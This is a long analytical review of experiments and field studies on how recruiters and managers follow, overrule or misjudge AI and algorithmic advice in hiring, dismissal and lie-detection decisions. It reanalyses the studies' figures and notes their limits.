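A recruiter might also rely on an AI to avoid work. In the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop paying attention.

His argument starts with a simple model. A recruiter can investigate an applicant, which takes effort but always reveals the right decision, or she can go with whatever the AI's output makes more likely. Let C be the cost of investigating, measured as a fraction of the value of a right decision, and let p be the chance that going with the AI is right. She investigates only if:

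1 − C > p

Suppose C is 0.1. If a mediocre AI leaves her 80% sure, she investigates and makes the right decision every time. If a better AI leaves her 95% sure, she doesn't investigate, and she gets one decision in 20 wrong. She is better off with the better AI, because the effort she saves outweighs the harm to her from the mistakes. Her employer is worse off, because it is harmed by the mistakes and doesn't benefit from the effort she saves.

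To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. He told them to judge only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so he knew who was above the required standard. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, which averaged about $40, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

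He gave some recruiters no AI and others an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and he told those with an AI how accurate it was. They judged four applications alone and eight with their AI, and after each one they found out whether they had been right. The main results come from the next 32 applications, which they judged without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

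The table compares the recruiters' results with the results each AI would have achieved alone. Agreement is the share of the recruiters' decisions that matched the AI's recommendation.

| AI the recruiters had | AI alone | Recruiters with the AI | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | – |
| 75% accurate | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 85% | 74% | 74% |
| Almost perfect | Over 99% | 85% | 85% |

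The recruiters with the 85% AI did no better than those with the 75% AI, even though they got much more accurate advice. They did one point worse, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5).

Dell'Acqua's evidence that recruiters with the 85% AI did worse than those with the 75% AI comes from another measure, which he had also registered in advance. It combined each decision with how sure the recruiter was, so confident mistakes lowered the score more than hesitant ones. On a scale from 1 to 10, recruiters scored 7.08 with no AI, 7.16 with the 85% AI and 7.37 with the 75% AI. The difference between the two AI groups was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The two groups made about the same number of right decisions, so most of the difference probably reflects how sure they were.

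The evidence about effort is also narrower than the title suggests. Recruiters without an AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds more, while those with the 85% AI spent about the same time as those without one. The weaker AI seems to have increased recruiters' effort, but there is no good evidence that the better one reduced it. The number of times recruiters clicked to reveal details of an application did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

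### Would the AI have done better alone?

The most striking result in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), a critique of the experiment, is that recruiters added almost nothing to the accuracy of the 75% AI and lowered that of the 85% AI to 74%. Collins argues that employers should take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to make them pay more attention.

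The published figures allow a rough estimate of the recruiters' mistakes. For every 100 applications, the AI with 85% accuracy would be right on 85 and wrong on 15. Recruiters agreed with it on 74 and made the right decision on 74, so they must have caught about 8 of its mistakes and wrongly overruled it about 18 times. They missed nearly half of its errors, which is consistent with automation bias, but they made more mistakes by rejecting correct recommendations.

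The same calculation implies that recruiters using the 75% AI caught almost all of its 25 mistakes but also rejected about 23 of its correct recommendations. That is hard to believe of people who got only 72% right by themselves. If they had ignored the AI completely, and their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, they would have agreed with it on about 61% of applications, but the reported figure is 53%. Perhaps they deliberately went against an AI they had little faith in, or perhaps the paper measures agreement differently from accuracy.

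Recruiters had no good reason to overrule the almost perfect AI, since Dell'Acqua had told them it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still overruled it on about 15% of applications. Experienced recruiters gained less from this AI than inexperienced ones did, but seemed to gain more than them from the 75% AI. Dell'Acqua attributes both results to experienced recruiters' greater independence. That independence helps only when the AI makes mistakes that a recruiter can spot.

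These results also undermine the model's main assumption, that a recruiter who makes the effort will always find the right answer. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is a simplification. But without an AI, recruiters were right only 72% of the time, so a recruiter who worked hard on every application might still have done worse than one who accepted everything the 85% AI recommended. His argument makes more sense where careful checking reveals the truth, as it might if an AI had mixed up two employees' records.

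Recruiters with the high-quality AI made slightly better decisions than recruiters with no AI, although the difference was not statistically significant. Collins also shows that *Co-Intelligence*, a popular book by Ethan Mollick, exaggerates the result by claiming that recruiters with the high-quality AI did worse than those with a low-quality AI or no AI.

Whether employers should follow Collins's advice depends on how closely their decisions resemble this task. Dell'Acqua told recruiters to consider only mathematical ability, which a test can measure but a résumé barely shows. Someone hiring a colleague also cares about reliability, judgement and whether the person wants the job. An AI that is 85% accurate at assessing mathematical ability could be much less accurate at assessing these other things.

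### Why did people follow the AI so much more in one experiment?

The headline figures for these experiments aren't comparable, because people often agree with an AI by coincidence. One way to adjust for this is to imagine that everyone either follows the AI completely or ignores it. The share who follow it is then:

share following = (observed agreement − agreement expected without the AI) / (1 − agreement expected without the AI)

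If people would agree with an AI half the time anyway and in fact agree 90% of the time, the share who follow it is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 80%. Real people don't divide neatly into those who always follow the AI and those who ignore it, so the figures below are only a rough common scale.

| Experiment | Observed agreement | Expected without the AI | Implied share following |
|---|---|---|---|
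| Wilson and colleagues, severe bias, high-status jobs | 90% | 49% | 81% |
| Gaudeul and colleagues, clear difference in grades | 55% | 50% | 10% |
| Dell'Acqua, 85% AI | 74% | 66% | 24% |
| Dell'Acqua, almost perfect AI | 85% | 72% | 45% |

The differences are large even after this adjustment. The most likely reason is that Wilson and colleagues matched their qualified applicants. A participant who can't decide between four similar résumés has no reason not to follow the ticks. In the other two experiments the applicants differed, so people could form their own opinion and defend it. The professionals in Italy and Germany had also stated which characteristics they preferred before seeing any applicants, which may have made them more attached to their own judgement.

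If this is right, an AI will influence a recruiter most when she has narrowed the applicants down to a few she likes equally. Its influence would then be hard to detect, because she could truthfully say that everyone she picked was well qualified.

Time pressure is a weaker explanation. Wilson and colleagues gave people four minutes for five résumés, or 48 seconds each, because they expected hurried people to fall back on biased habits. But Dell'Acqua's recruiters followed the AI less, even though they spent only 20 to 30 seconds on each application. They could have taken longer, and a deadline may affect people differently from working quickly by choice. In Shaw and Nave's experiment on reasoning puzzles, though, a 30-second limit did not make people follow a chatbot's wrong answers more often.

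Expertise probably made some difference. Professional recruiters have their own methods, and after a career of judging applicants they may find it harder to accept that a machine does it better. But experience made no detectable difference among the volunteers in the United States. The two experiments on professionals also differed from the other experiment in many ways besides who took part, so they can't show that expertise was the cause.

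Pay may also have affected the results, because the professionals and the freelance recruiters earned more for better choices and the online volunteers did not. Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to think about each applicant. It should also make them follow an AI that is more accurate than they are, but it didn't here. People who are paid for accuracy may try harder without learning whether their own judgement or the AI's is better.

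None of the experiments reproduced the stakes of hiring. A bad choice cost participants a few dollars or euros at most, and no applicant missed out on a job. A recruiter who has to work with the person she hires might study the résumés more closely, or she might follow the AI so that she can blame it if the new employee turns out badly. The next section examines records from a Danish recruitment firm, which come closer to showing what recruiters do when they fill real vacancies.

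### Did the AI's advice have any tone?

The researchers did not compare confident with hesitant advice, or warm with neutral advice, in any of the three experiments, and the interfaces left little room for tone. Wilson and colleagues used ticks and crosses, and Gaudeul and colleagues used a table of grades. Dell'Acqua gave recruiters a recommendation on each application and varied how often the recommendations were right.

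Dell'Acqua did vary how he described the AI to recruiters, though this description was not part of the AI's advice. He told recruiters with the 85% AI that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the company was "very pleased" with the results. He told those with the 75% AI that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes", and that the company was "pleased".

Collins points out that nobody can tell whether recruiters responded to the accuracy figures or to how the AI was described. To find out, researchers would need to give some recruiters the 85% AI with the modest description and others the 75% AI with the enthusiastic one. Collins suspects that the difference between 75% and 85% had little effect, since people tend not to react much to such differences. If the wording made recruiters spend less time on each application, an employer might be able to keep them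 alert by introducing the same AI more cautiously. Other experimenters have tried warning recruiters directly about an AI's errors, which might also keep them from deferring to it too much.

Ticks and crosses can also convey more confidence than is justified, because a tick looks the same whether an applicant is far better than the others or only slightly better. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the four qualified applicants were about equal, but a severely biased AI gave two of them a tick and the other two a cross. The volunteers who followed the ticks saw no confident language, but the display implied a clear difference between the applicants. An accurate display would have shown all four as suitable and left the choice to the recruiter.

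## Do managers rely on algorithms too little rather than too much?

The professionals in the European Commission's experiment lost money by largely ignoring an AI, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters sometimes overruled an almost perfect one. Both results are consistent with decades of psychological research in which simple formulas have usually outperformed expert judgement. If the same is true of personnel decisions, managers may lose more by overruling good advice than by following bad advice. An AI that sounded more certain might then improve their decisions by making them defer more often.

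### Can a formula choose employees better than an expert?

A recruiter who reads an applicant's test scores, interview ratings and work history usually forms an overall impression. A formula instead gives each of these a fixed weight and adds them up. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared experts' overall judgements with formulas across 25 samples from 17 studies. With one possible exception, the experts had all the information the formulas used. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and later outcomes, where 0 means the prediction was useless and 1 means it was perfect.

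| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Average grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

To see what the gap in job performance means for a choice between two applicants, suppose that predictions and performance both follow a bell curve. The chance that the applicant with the higher prediction turns out to be the better worker is then:

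chance of choosing the better applicant = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Here r is the correlation, and the arcsine is in radians. The formula would choose the better applicant about 65% of the time and the expert about 59%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An employer that fills hundreds of jobs a year could measure that difference, but a manager who hires two people a year would never notice it, which may help explain why managers keep trusting their own judgement.

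The experts did worse even though they knew the jobs and the organisations and often had more information about the applicants than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues put much of this down to inconsistency. A recruiter may normally give test scores a lot of weight but disregard them for an applicant who charms her. In the research they cite, a formula that copied an expert's own average weights predicted better than the expert did, so such departures from usual practice mostly added error rather than insight.

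Formulas don't always predict better than people. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a review by Grove, Zald and colleagues of studies on health and behaviour, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, but substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies. A formula fits the people it was built on better than it fits the next group. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this to the research on selection, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the outcomes.

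It is also unclear how far these results apply to a chatbot. The formulas often used scores that people had given in interviews and practical exercises, and Kuncel and colleagues conclude that people are good at collecting information but poor at combining it. Unlike a formula, which is consistent by design, a language model that reads an applicant's file and writes a paragraph about him applies no fixed weights, so it may share some of the expert's inconsistency.

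### What happened when managers overruled a hiring test?

Those comparisons were between experts and formulas, but managers at work usually see an algorithm's output and then decide whether to follow it. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 445 such managers at 15 companies. The jobs were routine service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work, and half of the workers who had left had stayed 99 days or less. An algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red based on an online questionnaire about their skills and personality. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred.

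The companies introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed just over 25% longer. Managers could overrule the test throughout, so the gain came from giving managers a test rather than replacing them with one.

Some managers overruled it much more than others. Whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for each green applicant she had passed over, and whenever she hired a red one, they counted one for each green or yellow applicant. They then calculated:

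exception rate = exceptions made / most exceptions possible

Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. She made three exceptions, because she passed over three greens to hire the yellow. The most she could have made is 19, by hiring both reds and a yellow, so her exception rate is 3/19, or 16%.

The average rate in the companies was 22%. A manager who ignored the colours completely would have a rate of about 32% in a group of applicants with the average mix of colours and the average share hired. The managers therefore seem to have used the test but overruled it often.

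A manager might overrule the test because she knows something it missed, or because she is biased or mistaken. Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicants, those who overruled it more often hired people who left sooner. If these managers had mainly been acting on good information, their hires should have stayed longer. Perhaps they were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers, but at the companies that recorded output per hour, there was no evidence that overruling the test more often went with higher output.

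The main weakness is that the researchers could not see job offers. If every green applicant turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the data would wrongly count this as overruling the test. Workers might also leave sooner from workplaces that good applicants avoid. Hoffman and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing managers at the same location, but nobody had assigned the managers to overrule the test more or less often. Their result is also an average, so a manager who made 50 exceptions may still have been right about ten of them.

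### Do managers overrate their own judgement?

Overconfidence would explain why managers overrule good advice. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler tested this directly in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (2022). They recruited 744 people online in the United States to play workers and 754 to play managers. The workers solved visual puzzles and counted zeros in grids, then did a "job" that combined the two tasks. The managers studied the results of 20 workers, then picked the better worker from each of several pairs, knowing only the workers' gender and their scores on the two earlier tasks.

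Each manager could make these choices herself or delegate them all to an algorithm, and she earned £2 if the choice in one randomly selected pair was right. The algorithm chose correctly 67% of the time and the managers 56%. Delegating would therefore have earned a manager about 22 pence more on average, but only 34.1% of them did so.

When Dargnies and colleagues told managers how well they had done at picking workers, the share who handed the decision to the algorithm rose to 49.8%. The rise came mainly from managers who stood to gain from the algorithm, and it was larger among those who had overrated themselves. The feedback therefore improved managers' judgement of when to defer, which a general warning or a reassuring tone might not do. About half still kept the decision, and some were right to because they chose better than the algorithm.

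Explaining how the algorithm worked made no significant difference. It didn't win over the workers either, 53% of whom preferred to have a human manager choose between them and a rival. They cared more about which information the algorithm used. When the researchers removed gender from its calculations and told the workers, the share who preferred a human manager fell to 41%.

The "managers" in this experiment were volunteers who spent about nine minutes on it, but professional recruiters can also underestimate AI. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes a trial by Brian Jabarian, who works at the school, and Luca Henkel. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Applicants whom the AI interviewed were 12% more likely to receive a job offer,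 although about 60% of the recruiters surveyed had expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality.

People made all the hiring decisions in this trial, after assessing the interview and a standardised test. The recruiters misjudged how useful the AI's interviews would be, but the trial did not test whether they would have followed or overruled the AI's advice. The AI collected the information and people combined it, which is the reverse of the division of labour that Kuncel and colleagues' conclusion would suggest.

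### Can a recruiter distrust algorithms and still follow one?

Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022), in *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, compared what recruiters said about an algorithm with what they did. They gave 694 people involved in hiring in France two résumés for an HR manager position, one of which matched the job description much better than the other. Some recruiters received no advice. The others received a recommendation from either a human expert or an algorithm, for either the stronger résumé or the weaker one.

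The recruiters said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale, but they were more likely to follow the algorithm when it was wrong. Without advice, 35.8% ranked the weaker résumé first, compared with 40% when the human expert recommended it and 55.4% when the algorithm did. Correct advice from either source made no significant difference to how they scored the résumés.

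Their distrust was mild. Even recruiters who had received the algorithm's wrong advice gave it about 6.5 out of 9 for trustworthiness, compared with 6.9 for the human expert's wrong advice. The human's advice came as extracts from telephone conversations, while the algorithm ranked applicants by how closely they matched the job. A ranking may look more exact than a conversation, so the format may account for some of the algorithm's influence.

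Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux are cautious about calling this automation bias, because more than a third of recruiters chose the weaker résumé even when they had no advice. They also point out that recruiters may have assumed the algorithm had noticed something they had missed. That would be reasonable with a good algorithm, though these recruiters had both résumés in front of them. In an exploratory analysis, more experienced recruiters were, if anything, more likely to follow the wrong recommendation.

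This fits with the reluctance that Dargnies and colleagues found, because the task differed between the experiments. The managers in the online game had to give up their choices before seeing any recommendation, so they needed to believe that the algorithm was better than they were. The French recruiters gave up nothing and already had the recommendation on the screen, so to follow it they only had to suspect that it might be right. A manager could therefore argue against buying hiring software and later follow its rankings without feeling that she had changed her mind.

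A manager can make avoidable mistakes both by ignoring software and by following it without question. Suppose she would get 70% of hiring decisions right on her own, and the software would get 80% right. Out of 100 decisions, she refuses to consult it on 70 and follows it without question on the other 30. She makes 49 correct decisions alone and 24 with the software, or 73 in total. She would have made 80 by always following it. But she also accepted six wrong recommendations, and she might have caught some of them by reading the files.

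### What did recruiters do with real vacancies?

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment firm and job portal, worked on between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an AI listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the list and then search the database themselves, or go straight to their own search. They skipped the list for 37% of the jobs.

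Kaya and Bogers measured how likely recruiters were to contact women in the database, relative to men. A ratio of 1 means recruiters were equally likely to contact women and men, while a ratio of 0.8 means that if they contacted ten of every 1,000 men, they contacted eight of every 1,000 women.

| Candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, if the firm had contacted them automatically | 0.699 |
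| Everyone contacted by recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Everyone contacted by recruiters who looked at the list | 0.854 |
| – those they chose from the list | 0.791 |
| – those they found in their own searches afterwards | 0.876 |

The recruiters chose a more balanced group from the AI's list than its own top recommendations, and the candidates they found themselves were the most balanced of all. The volunteers in the experiments with biased recommendations, by contrast, had copied the AI's imbalance. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender, so the recruiters made their choices without seeing them. Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers conclude that the combination of human and AI is "more than the sum of its parts".

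That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because recruiters decided for each job whether to look at the list, often based on the job's difficulty or industry. The ratio ranged from 0.37 for jobs in telecommunications to 3.19 for those in hairdressing and personal care. The AI's own lists offer a rough check. Its top recommendations had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters looked, and the published averages imply about 0.68 for the jobs where they didn't. Whether recruiters would open a list couldn't have affected what the AI put in it, so the difference of 0.03 must come from something else, probably the jobs themselves. The difference between recruiters who looked and those who didn't was only 0.041, and most of that could have the same cause.

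A balanced list is also not necessarily a list of the best candidates. Jobindex knows how candidates responded, but not whom the employers eventually hired. More balanced lists received very slightly more positive replies, so there is no sign that balance made the matches worse. But the records can't show how often recruiters rejected a candidate they should have contacted.

### When does a manager's own judgement help?

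The best evidence on whether people improve an AI's decisions comes from outside hiring. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing.

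The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, combining the two improved on both, but when the AI did better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when advice about it is wrong. Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern, since the 85%-accurate AI would have done better without them.

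Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published up to the middle of 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. If it now outperforms people at more tasks, the pattern they found suggests that people's corrections will more often do harm. Newer evidence from hiring is more encouraging about combining people and AI, but it is inconclusive. The Jobindex records can be used to compare people, an AI and both together, but only on gender balance, not accuracy. The trial with 70,000 applicants had no group in which the AI made the hiring decisions, so it can't show whether the recruiters made better decisions than the AI would have.

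These are averages, and a manager has to decide about one recommendation at a time. She should overrule it only if what she knows makes it more likely to be wrong than right. If the AI is right on 80% of its recommendations, the odds start at four to one in its favour, and a new fact changes them as follows:

odds that the AI is right = 4 × (how often the fact turns up when the AI is right / how often it turns up when the AI is wrong)

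Suppose the AI recommends rejecting an applicant, and the manager discovers that it has confused his employment history with someone else's. If she would find such a mix-up in 30% of its wrong recommendations and 2% of its right ones, the odds that the AI is right fall from 4 to 4 × 2/30, or about 0.27. That is a 21% chance of being right, so she should overrule it.

Suppose instead that there is no mix-up, but the applicant was friendly and fluent in his interview. If that is true of 40% of the people the AI wrongly rejects and 30% of those it rightly rejects, the odds that the AI is right fall only to three to one, or a 75% chance. The interview may feel like stronger evidence to the manager because she experienced it herself, but on its own it doesn't justify overruling the AI.

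This may be why extra information did so little for the experts whom Kuncel and colleagues studied. They had more information than the formula used, but much of it may have been like the pleasant interview. Kuncel and colleagues also argue that the main elements of jobs have been quite stable, and that a formula keeps most of its accuracy unless something that used to count in an applicant's favour starts to count against him. This is their answer to defenders of expert judgement, who sometimes say that a formula can't keep up as jobs change. A manager who thinks a quality has become more important can give it more weight in the formula for every applicant, rather than considering it only for those she likes.

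A manager's knowledge is worth more when it concerns something the formula leaves out. She may know that the team is about to lose its only German speaker, or that an applicant's poor reference came from a supervisor he had reported for fraud. Such facts are probably more common in dismissals than in hiring, because she has worked with the employee. The research on formulas is also about predicting how people will perform, whereas a dismissal for misconduct depends on what one employee did and why. Data about other workers can't establish whether he falsified his timesheet, but the manager can check the entries and ask him.

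## What do experiments show about discipline and dismissal?

Results from hiring experiments may not carry over to dismissals. Unlike most rejected applicants, a dismissed employee is someone the manager knows, and he loses a job he already has. The manager will probably have to tell him why, and she may have to defend her reasons to an appeal panel or a court.

These differences could make a manager either more or less likely to follow an AI's advice. A manager who has worked with an employee for two years has her own view of him, and people in the hiring experiments seemed to follow an AI less when they had reason to hold their own opinion. Having to explain her decision may also make her read the file more carefully. But if she dreads the conversation, she may welcome a recommendation that seems to make the decision for her. And if she already dislikes the employee, she may be more willing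 to accept advice against him.

Researchers seem to have run far fewer experiments on discipline and dismissal than on hiring. Strobel (2025), in the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, listed two experiments on algorithms in hiring and one on algorithms in dismissal. Researchers have also studied managers and recruiters filling real jobs, whereas the dismissal experiments in this section all used imaginary cases or laboratory tasks.

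*An Experimental Test of Algorithmic Dismissals* (Corgnet, 2023), which Strobel cites, compares how workers react when a human boss or an algorithm decides which of two workers to dismiss. The algorithm always dismissed the less productive worker, while human bosses could choose freely. Dismissed workers reacted more negatively to the human bosses' decisions. They may have resented a boss who could have spared them, and a boss bound by the same rule might have provoked less anger. Because the experiment compares a human's decisions with an algorithm's, it can't show how a boss responds to an algorithm's advice.

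### Did people dismiss a teacher because of a score?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, studied a decision closer to one a manager would make. Participants imagined sitting on a Dutch school board, which decides whom to employ and can include parents and other volunteers. The board could keep only two of three teachers who had finished a trial year.

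For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by someone in HR and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had. They told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate.

The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation. To dismiss her, participants had to set aside a positive or mixed account of her work. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc took the idea from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good reputation.

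They ran the experiment twice with members of the public and once with civil servants. The table shows which teacher people chose to dismiss.

| Participants | Source of the scores | Lowest score | Worst evaluation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | Algorithm | 11.5% | 77.3% | 11.2% |
| | Consultants | 11.9% | 81.0% | 7.1% |
| 904 members of the public | Algorithm | 10.8% | 81.6% | 7.6% |
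| | Consultants | 9.5% | 83.3% | 7.2% |
| 1,345 civil servants | Algorithm | 4.8% | 89.1% | 6.0% |
| | Consultants | 8.6% | 83.9% | 7.5% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias in experiments where people chose which teacher to dismiss. Most chose the teacher with the worst evaluation, whether the scores came from an algorithm or from consultants. Members of the public were about equally likely to follow either source, while civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than the consultants.

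The scores may have had even less influence than these figures suggest. In several groups, nearly as many people dismissed the teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Some of those who seemed to follow the score may therefore have had another reason or chosen carelessly. Everyone saw scores before deciding, so the experiment can't show how many people chose differently because of them.

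The case had no correct answer, so it is also unclear whether people were right to overrule the scores. If the scores were 95% accurate, most participants relied on them too little. But they ignored the consultants' scores about as often as the algorithm's, so this would not be a special aversion to algorithms. They may have found a description of a teacher's work more convincing than a number.

The written evaluation probably explains why these participants resisted the advice and the résumé screeners studied by Wilson and colleagues did not. Managers deciding on a dismissal often have similar evidence, so the Dutch result is mildly reassuring.

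Agreement between a score and a human evaluation is less reassuring if the two aren't independent. An HR officer who sees an employee's low score before writing his evaluation may write a harsher one. A manager who then reads both may think that two sources agree, when the evaluation partly repeats the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ruled this out in their experiment by making the score and the evaluation conflict.

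### Did it matter who the teacher was?

People may follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person it concerns, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. To test this, they gave the teacher with the lowest score either a typical Dutch surname or the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. They analysed only participants of Dutch descent, with 792 in the second public experiment and 1,203 among the civil servants.

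The table shows how many people dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Source of the scores | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Overall, 12.3% of members of the public dismissed the teacher when she had a Moroccan surname, compared with 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction (p = 0.04, compared with 0.08 on the usual two-sided test). It was not significant after the researchers excluded people who had not read the task properly.

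Most of the difference between surnames came from people who thought consultants had produced the scores. Among people who thought an algorithm had produced them, the difference was one percentage point. With about 200 people per surname, the surname's true effect in the algorithm group could plausibly range from about five points fewer dismissals to seven points more. The researchers found no significant difference between the two sources, so they had no evidence that an algorithm reduced or increased the bias. The experiment is weak evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

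There is another problem with calling this selective adherence. The teacher named El Amrani always had the lowest score, so the experiment can't distinguish participants who trusted the score more because it fitted a stereotype from those who would have dismissed her whatever her score. To do that, the researchers would have had to give her a high score in some cases.

The result did not replicate among civil servants, who were less likely to dismiss the teacher when she had a Moroccan surname (5.0% against 8.3%). They took part in February 2021, a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials had wrongly accused many families of fraud. About a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a public body using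 algorithms.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They also consider whether training had made civil servants less prejudiced, or whether participants wanted to look fair in a survey linked to the government. Nobody gave civil servants the same task before the scandal, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Some evidence suggests the scandal made them wary of algorithms in particular. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that was not significant. If the scandal was the cause, how much managers defer to an AI may depend partly on recent news.

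### Do people resist a confident accusation?

The teachers' scores were predictions of performance, but a misconduct case often depends on whether the manager believes the employee's explanation. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond when an AI labels someone a liar.

The researchers analysed the answers of 373 people, who each judged ten short accounts of personal experiences, half of them deceptive. Beside each account, a slider from "lie" to "truth" showed the verdict of an AI lie detector that the researchers had invented. A verdict closer to either end indicated more confidence. Participants gave their own judgement on an identical slider. The AI was right 54% of the time for some participants and 89% for the others, and the researchers told participants how accurate their AI was.

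Loconte and colleagues compared each participant's rating of an account with the AI's, on a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). Participants' ratings were 19.4 points higher than the AI's when it called an account a lie, but only about 5 points lower when it called an account true.

The gap also grew with the AI's confidence. For accusations, it rose from 7.9 points at the lowest confidence level to 26.4 at the highest with the 89% AI, and from 5.8 to 39.5 with the 54% AI. The researchers conclude that people reject an AI's accusations more when it is more confident.

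The gap between the AI's verdict and a participant's answer is a misleading measure of rejection, because a confident AI's verdict is further from the middle of the scale. Suppose a participant would rate an account at 50 without advice, and always moves halfway to the AI's verdict. If the verdict is 45, she answers 47.5, a gap of 2.5 points. If it is 5, she answers 27.5, a gap of 22.5 points. The second gap is nine times as large, but she gave the AI the same weight both times, and the confident accusation left her much more suspicious. A larger gap therefore doesn't show that an AI that sounds certain of an employee's guilt might do him less harm with managers than one that sounds unsure.

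Participants' own answers are more useful. Adding the average gaps to the midpoint of each range of AI verdicts gives these approximate ratings for accounts that the AI called lies.

| AI's confidence in the accusation | AI's rating | People with the 89% AI | People with the 54% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 45 | 53 | 51 |
| Low | 36 | 47 | 51 |
| Moderate | 26 | 40 | 47 |
| High | 16 | 41 | 43 |
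| Highest | 5 | 31 | 45 |

Participants' judgments were less extreme than the AI's, but they generally became more suspicious as it became more confident. Their ratings fell by more than 20 points between the least and most confident accusations from the 89% AI, but by only about 6 points with the 54% AI. People sensibly paid less attention to the confidence of an AI they knew to be poor.

The researchers assigned the AI's confidence at random, so a very confident accusation was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. About 89% of the better AI's accusations were correct at every level of confidence, so the best answer to any of them was about 11. Participants generally trusted the accounts too much, but they also responded to the AI's confidence.

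Evidence still suggests that people hesitate to accuse others of lying. When the 89% AI classified an account as a lie with its highest confidence, participants rated the account about 19 points below the middle of the scale, compared with about 30 points above the middle when it classified an account as true with its highest confidence. Loconte and colleagues relate this difference to the theory that people assume others are honest unless they have a strong reason not to. They also mention the social consequences of a false accusation, although participants faced none.

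This hesitation, together with people's confidence in their own judgement, made them less accurate than the better AI. Given one true and one deceptive account, that AI rated the true one as more truthful about 90% of the time, while people who used it did so 76% of the time. They still tended to think they were slightly better at the task than the AI, and those who rated themselves more highly departed further from its verdicts. With the 54% AI, the difference in accuracy between people and the AI was not statistically significant.

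### Is detecting lies like investigating misconduct?

The task partly resembled a disciplinary inquiry. Of the 406 accounts the researchers used, 144 were about missing a deadline at work, and the writer might have lied to avoid looking forgetful or disorganised. Managers hear such excuses, and they might well receive an AI's assessment of whether an employee's written explanation is believable.

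But a manager can check whether an employee's account is true, as well as judge how honest it sounds. If an employee says that a colleague held up his work, the manager can read their emails and ask the colleague. Participants could do neither, and they spent an average of 49 seconds on each account. They knew nothing about the writer and gained nothing by being right, and no writer lost a job because of their answers. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond when an AI flags an account as suspect than of how they would conclude an investigation.

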